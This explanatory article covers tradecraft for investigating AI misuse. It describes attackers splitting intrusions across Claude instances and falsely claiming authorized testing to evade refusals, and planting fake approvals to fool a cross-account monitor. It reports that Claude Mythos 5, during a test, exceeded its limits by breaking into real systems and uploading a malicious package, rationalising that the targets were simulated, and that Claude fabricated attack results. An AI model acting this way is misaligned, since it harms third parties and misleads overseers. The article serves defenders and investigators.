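# Analytic tradecraft for investigating AI misuse with the help of language models

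## What does an investigation of AI misuse have to decide, and what do language models do in it?

AI companies, security firms and government agencies investigate people who use AI systems for hacking, fraud, surveillance, propaganda or weapons work. An investigator usually starts from an alert about an account, then decides whether to ban the account, warn a victim or call the police, and sometimes whether to publish a report. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do part of this work. They sort alerts, link related accounts and summarize logs that are too long for anyone to read.

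Analytic tradecraft is the set of methods and standards that analysts use to get from evidence to a stated judgment. Intelligence agencies developed most of it decades before anyone could misuse a chatbot. It also applies to AI misuse investigations because in both kinds of work the evidence is partial and the people who left it may be trying to deceive.

### One case, from alert to report

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, detected suspicious activity on its platform. Its Threat Intelligence team spent the next ten days working out the extent of the activity and found a hacking operation against roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The team banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic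 published its account of the case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on November 13 and labeled the hackers GTG-1002.

The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It split each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to separate instances of the model. A job such as checking whether a password works looks innocent by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did the scanning, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

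OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar sequence in more general terms. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then look at it in context, including the user's behavior over time. They dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer review or ban the user. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Banned users can appeal.

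Some cases start with a tip from people rather than detection by a machine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner for the company's discovery of a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

A ban comes early in this sequence because the company only needs to establish that the account broke its rules. It doesn't need to know who was behind the account or why they did it. Anthropic was banning GTG-1002's accounts while it was still mapping the operation.

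### Five separate judgments

It can be hard to tell whether an activity is misuse, because security professionals run the same scans as attackers, but with the owner's permission. Analysts call evidence diagnostic when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. A scan is not very diagnostic, because it is about equally probable whether the activity is misuse or authorized testing. The wider pattern in the GTG-1002 case was more diagnostic. According to Anthropic, the attack eventually triggered detection because it was sustained. Few legitimate testers would probe thirty unrelated organizations, including government agencies, at once.

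Attribution is a judgment about which person, group or state is behind an activity, and an investigator may be able to reach only part of the answer. Anthropic traced about seventy fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles. The account holder may also be a victim. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys (the credentials software uses to connect to a model), so the traffic appeared under the names of the keys' legitimate owners. In its announcement about GTG-1002, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that this was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but in the full report it stated this as fact. Neither document includes the evidence for the link to China.

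Even when investigators know who the actor is, they still have to determine intent. Anthropic called the GTG-1002 campaign espionage, and the operators' use of Claude to sort stolen data by intelligence value gives this some support. But people within one operation can have different intentions. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. OpenAI concluded that the center's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and did their research in good faith.

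An investigation also has to decide whether the misuse succeeded. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions among roughly thirty targets. Claude's output often overstated its findings, and it sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public, so an investigator who counted successes from those logs would have counted too many. Anthropic also sees only what passes through its own model. In influence operations, it writes, it can't see what happens after the content is published, and it relies on outside research to learn whether anyone paid attention.

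The last judgment is about uplift, which is how much more an actor achieved with AI than the same actor would have achieved without it. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of GTG-1002's tactical work, but that is a share of labor rather than a measure of uplift, since a well-funded group might have hired people to do the same work more slowly. The evidence for large uplift is that Claude made thousands of requests at peak, often several per second, which no human team could match. The evidence against it is that the hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools and had to check what Claude told them because some of its results were false. Nobody ran the same campaign without Claude, so there is no ground truth (a known correct answer) against which to score an estimate of uplift.

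Some investigators record these judgments separately and then combine them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They added up points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the observed or potential impact, to a maximum of 100. They chose addition because multiplication would give zero to any case in which one factor was missing, such as working malware with no known victim, or a novice who had produced a dangerous exploit by accident. GTG-1002 scored 100, although several low-risk actors used more than its 30 catalogued attack techniques. Two accounts can reach the same total for different reasons, so a reader who needs to know about intent or success still has to look at the component scores.

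### Where the language models come in

Sorting is the most common use. OpenAI lists "reasoning models" among the tools that flag accounts, alongside simpler classifiers and blocklists. McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, notes in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the FBI uses AI to help prioritize tips from the public, and that security agencies have deployed or are developing AI for translation. On log reading, Anthropic wrote that its team used Claude "extensively" to analyze the data in the GTG-1002 investigation, but did not say which tasks it gave the model or how anyone checked the results. McMahon also discusses models that draft the early phases of a report or develop lines of analysis, and considers the implications of these uses much less clear than those of routine processing. A model that proposes explanations or writes the draft can introduce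 its own errors.

More public detail exists on linking accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the problem that GTG-1002 posed. An ordinary monitor scores one conversation at a time, so an attacker who spreads a task over many accounts exposes only harmless-looking fragments. In the paper's tests, at modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20 percent of these distributed attacks, but essentially all attacks that split the task into steps within one conversation.

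Their system works in stages:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. The system compares this list with the centers of existing clusters of conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or opens a new one if none is close enough.
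3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from. If the new request looks suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold, the case goes to a language model.
4. That model receives the request together with the related conversations and judges whether they form one campaign.

Because the last step is rare, the delay is negligible for about 99 percent of traffic. With ten benign conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81 to 87 percent of campaigns while refusing 2.4 to 3.1 percent of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75 percent at a comparable false-alarm rate. With a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 66 percent and the ordinary monitor 55 percent, with about 1.5 percent of benign conversations refused. Brown and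 colleagues report that the system's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large.

These results come from simulated traffic, and a campaign counted as caught if the system refused any one of its harmful requests, which is a much weaker test than finding every account involved. A cluster is also evidence of similarity, not of common ownership, since two strangers working through the same security exercise could be grouped together. Suspects can also write text meant to mislead the model. When testers planted fake approvals in their conversations, the system caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82 percent.

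### Why most alarms are false

The ratio of benign to harmful traffic matters so much because of base rates. A base rate is how common something is among comparable cases, before anyone considers the evidence in the present case. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones.

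| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or 0.94 percent, so a flagged account is still almost certainly innocent even though the flag is strong evidence that it is malicious. Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the flag, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 95 times as probable for a malicious account as for an innocent one (95 percent divided by 1 percent), so it multiplies the odds by 95 and brings them to 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105.

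A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a reviewer with the same error rates examines all 10,094 flagged accounts. About 90 malicious and 100 innocent accounts would remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But a reviewer who sees only the first model's summary, or a second model that misjudges the same innocent security homework, will tend to repeat the first model's mistakes, and the share of correct flags will be lower.

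Brown and colleagues' harder test had one harmful conversation for every hundred benign ones, so harm was about a hundred times as common as in the invented company. Even with harm that common, a system with a false-alarm rate of 1.47 percent refuses about 400 benign conversations in a stream of 27,200 benign and 272 harmful ones.

### What the errors cost

Wrongful bans take a tool away from people who did nothing wrong, and at scale there are many such bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the previous six months, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to about 11 percent. These numbers cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions. They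 are not an error rate, because most banned users never appeal, including perhaps some who were wrongly banned, and the company itself decides the appeals.

An actor whom investigators miss can go on to kill people. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account, and the company banned it after human review. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning then required for a referral to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account today under its revised criteria. The company also found a second account only after the police released the perpetrator's name. OpenAI had detected the first account and recognized the misuse, but it misjudged what the person might go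 on to do. Lower thresholds for referral would catch more such people but, by the arithmetic above, would also send the police to many more who were never going to hurt anyone.

A false public attribution can cause harm outside the company by souring relations between states or sending defenders after the wrong group while the right one carries on. It is also hard to correct. Anthropic first wrote that GTG-1002 had made "thousands of requests per second" and a day later changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The company could check that number against its own records, but it has no comparable record of who employs a hacker. Outsiders had little to test the attribution with, since Anthropic published no indicators of compromise (technical traces of an intrusion, such as file fingerprints or network addresses) for the case. Some companies hedge their attributions.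 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of banned accounts as "likely originating from China".

### Where the tradecraft came from

Intelligence agencies have made errors of all these kinds, and their standards grew out of attempts to make fewer. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, argued after the Second World War that analysis should meet the standards of scholarship. He also pressed colleagues to say what they meant by words like "probable". Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, drew on cognitive psychology in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to argue that analysts tend to see what they expect to see, even when they know about this tendency. He therefore recommended structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit.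 The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a table and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

Such advice became rules after two intelligence failures. Before September 11, 2001, US agencies held scattered information about some of the hijackers but did not combine it. In October 2002, the agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Congress responded by passing the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. As McMahon recounts, the act required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of politics and based on proper tradecraft.

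ODNI issued its standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and replaced them with the present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine tradecraft standards. In outline, analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
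2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. consider alternative explanations;
5. address what matters to the reader, including implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, or that it has not changed;
8. make accurate judgments, without dodging the difficult ones;
9. use visual material where it helps.

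Under the second standard, ODNI distinguishes likelihood from analytic confidence, which people tend to confuse when they use a phrase like "high confidence". Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks a statement is, and the directive has a fixed scale of words for it. Analytic confidence is how well founded the analyst thinks the judgment is, given its sources and reasoning. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that an event has only an even chance of happening.

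The directive binds US intelligence agencies but not AI companies, though they may borrow from it. It exempts information that is purely for law enforcement. It also doesn't explicitly address the role of technology in analysis, so McMahon wants ODNI to update it while keeping the human analyst responsible for the result.

McMahon illustrates the third standard with an imaginary surveillance report. A team watches a suspected spy run red lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. If an AI tool condenses this to "drove evasively", it has replaced three observations with a conclusion, and the analyst can no longer see that the driver may have been lost. The same thing happens in a misuse case when a model summarizes a log as "the user conducted reconnaissance" and leaves out the commands.

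## Why is the evidence in these cases easy to misread?

A full log is better evidence than a summary, but an analyst can still misread it. The suspect wrote part of the log and may have lied, and the model wrote much of the rest and may have been wrong. The company also has records of only the part of the operation that ran on its own service.

### Users who claim permission

Some hackers pose as authorized testers to help them get past a model's refusals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist, GTG-2002, who may have hit at least 17 organizations in a month. The extortionist falsely claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts, and put this claim in the instruction file that Claude Code consults as it works. The extortionist used the same file to tell Claude how to attack and which targets to put first.

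The file accompanied every interaction, so an investigator who read fifty sessions would find the same claim behind all of them but would still have only one person's word for it. The claim also does little to distinguish honest testers from criminals, since both have reason to make it. The ransom notes, which demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, were much better evidence because security testers do not send them. Without a ransom note, an investigator might have to ask the supposed client whether it had ordered a test.

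Even real permission may not clear a suspect. One hacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. According to Anthropic, the money came from two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted.

In biology, a user can describe their purpose truthfully and still leave the question of misuse open. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants wanted to find mutations that made the virus more harmful, which could help people design vaccines or weapons. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, and this combination led Anthropic to investigate further. Scientists may also not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites the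 Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, which had thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its own cases intended harm.

Admissions deserve more weight than excuses, but people also exaggerate. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide who they were, then repeatedly told Claude their institutions and jobs. Anthropic checked these statements against the footers of their documents and public sources. A Russian team building a drone swarm claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged that they were freelancers rather than a state entity.

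### Accounts that point to the wrong person

The French-speaking activist mentioned earlier used a proxy to rotate among stolen API keys, so a single account's log contained both the activist's requests and the owner's normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. An investigator who looked only at the account would conclude that the first victim had attacked the others.

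Resellers cause a similar problem, because one account can contain the work of many people. Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and the application was about an hour of one customer's work.

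Some users do not know which model they are using. The Chinese AI company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes is likely affiliated with the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. The surveillance was real, but an investigator would have been wrong to infer that this user had chosen an American model or evaded Anthropic's regional block.

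### What one company can't see

Anthropic sees only how people use Claude. It writes that the GTG-1002 case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models" but gives no evidence from other models.

Operators can divide a scheme so that no single provider sees all of it. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as people looking for partners. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. Models from other companies suggested replies for hired workers and made the profile pictures.

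It is also risky to draw conclusions from missing evidence when investigators see only part of the activity. The developers of the platform behind the chikungunya request built a fallback that used a competitor's model for prompts Claude would refuse, so a drop in such requests to Claude would not have meant that the research had stopped. Similarly, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of government direction in several influence operations. If a government had paid for them, Claude's logs probably would not contain the contracts and bank transfers, so the lack of evidence there is only a weak reason to rule a government out.

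An event outside a conversation sometimes leaves a trace in it. A weapons cell in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to ask why it had failed. Anthropic could infer the failure from the question, but had only limited visibility into the rest of the program.

### Successes that did not happen

Claude overstated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign and, Anthropic writes, "occasionally fabricated data". It also documented the whole campaign in structured files that listed stolen passwords, extracted data and the progress of each attack, which makes those files less reliable as evidence. An investigator could easily mistake such a file for the attackers' own inventory of what they stole, when each entry is only a model's statement that something happened.

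To confirm an intrusion, an investigator needs evidence the model did not write, such as the reply from the victim's server or the victim's own records. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions but did not publish how it did so. The investigators also used Claude to analyze this data, and a model that summarizes another model's false claim of success may repeat it as fact.

Anthropic's wording in September 2026 reflects some of these differences, and a reader who ignores its qualifiers will mistake an untested claim for a finding. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers, GTG-10007, used Claude to search for zero-days, which are security flaws unknown to the product's maker. Anthropic writes that one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. It describes the flaws they found in a major security product more firmly, because they had validated those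 in their own lab. It writes only that the hackers who attacked an energy company "claimed" they could control car chargers in customers' homes.

### Harm that no human intended

Investigators usually assume that some person wanted the attack to happen. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which that assumption would have been wrong. Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The prompts told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave them access. In all four cases, the models broke into real systems.

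In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to open an account on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and needed an email address to do so. It first looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the email registration, but failed. It then switched to a disposable email service, opened the PyPI account and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

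An investigator at that company would have seen a throwaway email address, a malicious package and stolen credentials, and the obvious suspects would have been criminals and spies. The best evidence of what really happened was the test prompt, which only Anthropic and its testing partner were likely to have. Investigators should therefore consider the hypothesis that no human intended the harm, even when the evidence available to them doesn't suggest it, and those outside AI companies may have to ask the companies whether they were running tests. Some people still bore responsibility in this case, because they had told the model to hack something and had failed to isolate it.

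Anthropic misread these incidents at first. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly on the grounds that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. The evidence for that belief was Claude's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the written reasoning alone.

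By then, Anthropic had tested the belief in two ways. First, it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier conversation. These copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly done so at only about 1 percent of its steps. Second, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted against outside systems in about 45 percent of runs, much as before. The model gave up the original route only when Anthropic added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

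Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. An investigator therefore has to check a model's stated reasoning about its behavior like any other testimony. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. The company's first search for such incidents, which relied on AI agents and covered about 141,000 transcripts, also overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

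### The dispute over who GTG-1002 was

When Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025 without publishing its grounds, security specialists objected. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, wrote that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security consultant who complained that there was no "attribution hint". The missing indicators matter because other organizations can use such traces to find out whether the same attackers hit them too, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains.

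Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He also gave some grounds for the attribution. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, did not work weekends and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein had further evidence but could not disclose it.

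The overlap with earlier groups could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't judge it without the details. The working hours are weaker evidence because they fit a contractor or an ordinary office worker in the same time zone as well as a government employee, and an impostor could copy them. Anthropic's published correction concerned only the speed of the attack and left the attribution unchanged.

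Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, instead questioned the motive, arguing that a Chinese state group with its own private models would not normally run a secret campaign on a closely watched American service. Saade suggested that the hackers may have wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. Anthropic's later cases weaken this argument. In 2026 the company found apparent Chinese government contractors, a police unit and several AI companies using Claude covertly for routine work, so choosing Claude is weak evidence that someone wants to be caught.

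### Attribution when small groups can do more

In September 2026, Anthropic published more information than before, including indicators such as domain names and network addresses for many cases and confidence levels for some attributions. The wording and the published grounds still vary a good deal.

| Case | What Anthropic concluded | Main grounds it published |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, spying on Ukrainian and European governments | "Consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group; no confidence level | A Russian-speaking operator, methods, choice of targets |
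| GTG-84002, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | High confidence in a link to officials of the United Arab Emirates | An instruction file that named senior officials as recipients of the work |
| GTG-14022, monitoring of Chinese dissidents | Medium confidence that this was a contractor for government clients | Regular government-style briefings, some recommending action only a state could take |
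| GTG-14010, recruitment among Uyghurs in Syria | Low confidence that this was a contractor rather than a state body | Use of Chinese, intelligence priorities, bids drafted for government clients |
| GTG-54004, fake grassroots posts in Kenya | "Plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition; organization unknown | Pro-government tone, hashtags |

Readers have to check which part of a sentence the confidence level covers. In the case of the Uyghurs in Syria, the low confidence applies to whether the actor was a contractor or a state body, while Anthropic states without any confidence level that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. OpenAI's phrase "likely originating from China" is narrower, since it covers where the accounts came from and leaves open who directed them. Publishing indicators does not settle such questions either, because a network address can link two intrusions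 to the same server without revealing who paid for it.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts that for decades, investigators treated sophisticated operations as a sign of a state and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic now writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its examples include a lone French-speaking activist who gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

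Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of state groups but only 5 percent of criminal groups could once run a certain kind of campaign. Seeing such a campaign would have multiplied the odds that a state was behind it by 16. If AI raises the criminals' share to 60 percent, the same observation multiplies those odds by only about 1.3. Analysts can't estimate the real percentages from Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones. The cases show that some small actors can now run such campaigns but not how many do, so sophistication may still be some evidence of a state.

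Anthropic does not apply its own warning consistently. It infers "state-grade tradecraft" from the "breadth and sophistication" of research on American microwave weapons by GTG-17003, a user based in China. The user consulted more than a dozen databases, ranked sources by credibility and borrowed analytic frameworks from Western intelligence agencies, but a capable model can help one person do all of that. Better evidence of a state connection is that the user wrote briefings for restricted circulation among senior Chinese officials and described their job as defense intelligence writer, though the job title is again self-reported.

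Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes states from other attackers better than skill does. But analysts usually have to infer intent from the targets, which can support different conclusions. Anthropic calls GTG-10007's work espionage, and the group did scan foreign government networks. Yet two of its members were undergraduates, and Anthropic writes that the group aimed its hands-on intrusions only at victims inside China. Students practicing on whatever they could reach, or preparing for jobs in the security industry, might leave similar evidence.

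### Uplift needs a comparison

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But investigators see only what the actor did with AI and have to estimate what the same actor would have done without it.

Klein told CyberScoop that GTG-1002's work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. Whether AI made the campaign possible or only reduced the labor it required depends on how many people the group could have assigned to it. Jen Easterly, former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised the same problem when she wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools.

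Comparing the same organization before and after it adopted AI is somewhat better. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. It once had many teams of analysts, and now a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month. But the unit's budget, staff and priorities may have changed at the same time.

A randomized trial creates the missing comparison group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6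 percent) completed the core tasks.

The cell culture task shows how a case report could mislead. Of the 77 people with language models, 53 (about 69 percent) succeeded. An investigator who saw only those successes, each with a log of helpful advice, might credit the models with all of them. But 55 percent of the group without models succeeded too. At that rate, about 43 of the 77 would have succeeded without a model. That leaves about ten extra successes, and even this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059).

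So few people in the trial finished the core tasks that the result is compatible with anything from a large decrease in success to a 2.6-fold increase, so it does not prove that the models were useless. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to the benefit. Those who used models became less convinced that the models had helped, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. An actor's enthusiasm for AI in a chat log is therefore weak evidence of uplift.

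The size of the effect does not apply to misuse cases today. Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models with novices doing manual laboratory work, while GTG-1002 was a group of hackers who had built software that let a model act for them. Current models are also much more capable. Investigators still need a comparison, which a case report alone rarely provides.

### Rating the source and the claim separately

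Since the 1940s, defense and security agencies have used the Admiralty Code to grade information. It rates the source and the information separately, because a source's usual reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. A letter rates the source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information's credibility from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). Analysts use F or 6 when they cannot judge the source or the information, respectively.

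In AI misuse cases, the analyst first has to identify the source of each claim. A company's server log may deserve an A for reliability as a record of what Claude wrote. But if Claude wrote that a stolen password worked, Claude is the source of that claim and might deserve only a C. The claim itself might get a 3 (possibly true) until someone checks it.

The code tells analysts to rate source reliability and information credibility independently, but in practice they find this hard and tend to give reliable sources high credibility and unreliable ones low credibility. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people who receive the ratings. In these, 74 intelligence analysts and 175 nonexperts judged the accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness of information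 that carried different combinations of grades. Participants made some judgments more than once so that the researchers could check each person's consistency.

People were most consistent when the grades for source and information agreed moderately well. They were less consistent when one grade was high and the other low, or when both were very high or both very low. Their judgments of trustworthiness depended more on the source than on the information. In a misuse case, a reader might therefore trust a model's doubtful claim because it comes from a respected company's logs. How accurate people thought a piece of information was best predicted whether they would use it.

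Kelly and colleagues measured consistency, and a person can be consistently wrong, so their results give no reason to think that a code like "B3" makes a judgment more accurate. The results do suggest that the same person may read the same code differently on different days, so it would help to write the reasons for a grade next to it.

### One source that looks like several

The top credibility grade requires confirmation by other sources, but those sources may have taken the claim from the same place. Analysts call this circular reporting. One outlet publishes a claim, others repeat it without naming their source, and a reader counts each repetition as new evidence.

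Propagandists deliberately make a single source look like several. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that appeared on Sputnik's Telegram channel and on the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. According to Anthropic, a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories so that they seemed independently confirmed. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings.

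Treating copied reports as independent evidence can cause a large error. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability that the claim is true to 80 percent, and two independent reports raise it to 94 percent. If the second report copies the first, the probability should stay at 80 percent, however many more copies appear.

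Honest investigators can also create circular corroboration by accident. Anthropic found the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, then wrote that this project's reporting had "independently confirmed" the identities of the people involved. If the tip influenced whom Anthropic looked for, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be. In the Midnight Blizzard case, Anthropic bases its judgment partly on consistency with public reporting, so anyone who cites Anthropic as fresh confirmation of that reporting may count the same evidence twice. News articles that repeat Anthropic's "high confidence" about GTG-1002 add no evidence, but a language model that searches the web for corroboration could return dozens of them.

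An analyst has to trace each report to its origin and count the origins rather than the reports. Anthropic linked one surveillance platform to S2T, a company that journalists at Forbidden Stories had investigated in 2023. The journalists had relied on a company brochure from leaked Colombian military files, while Anthropic had observed a customer's activity on Claude in 2026. The two sources described similar capabilities, and neither was copied from the other. But they overlapped only on the earlier stages of the work, and Anthropic could not confirm the later stages described in the brochure, such as breaking into targets' devices.

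## How does weighing competing hypotheses work, and where can its scoring mislead?

An analyst who has traced each claim to its origin still has to decide which explanation the evidence favors. Most people start with the explanation they suspect and check whether the evidence fits it. It often does, because most evidence fits several explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter this habit, originally for use in studying deception.

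### The procedure

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. Keep any explanation that merely lacks evidence until something disproves it.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
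3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart, but keep a separate list of it.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
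6. Find the few items that drive the conclusion, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or someone had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you think less likely.
8. Say what future events would change your mind.

Heuer considers the third step perhaps the most important, because it shows which evidence is diagnostic. His example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein was consistent with every answer, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would have been more diagnostic, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning to retaliate. An analyst looking only to support a favorite hypothesis might have counted both as evidence for it.

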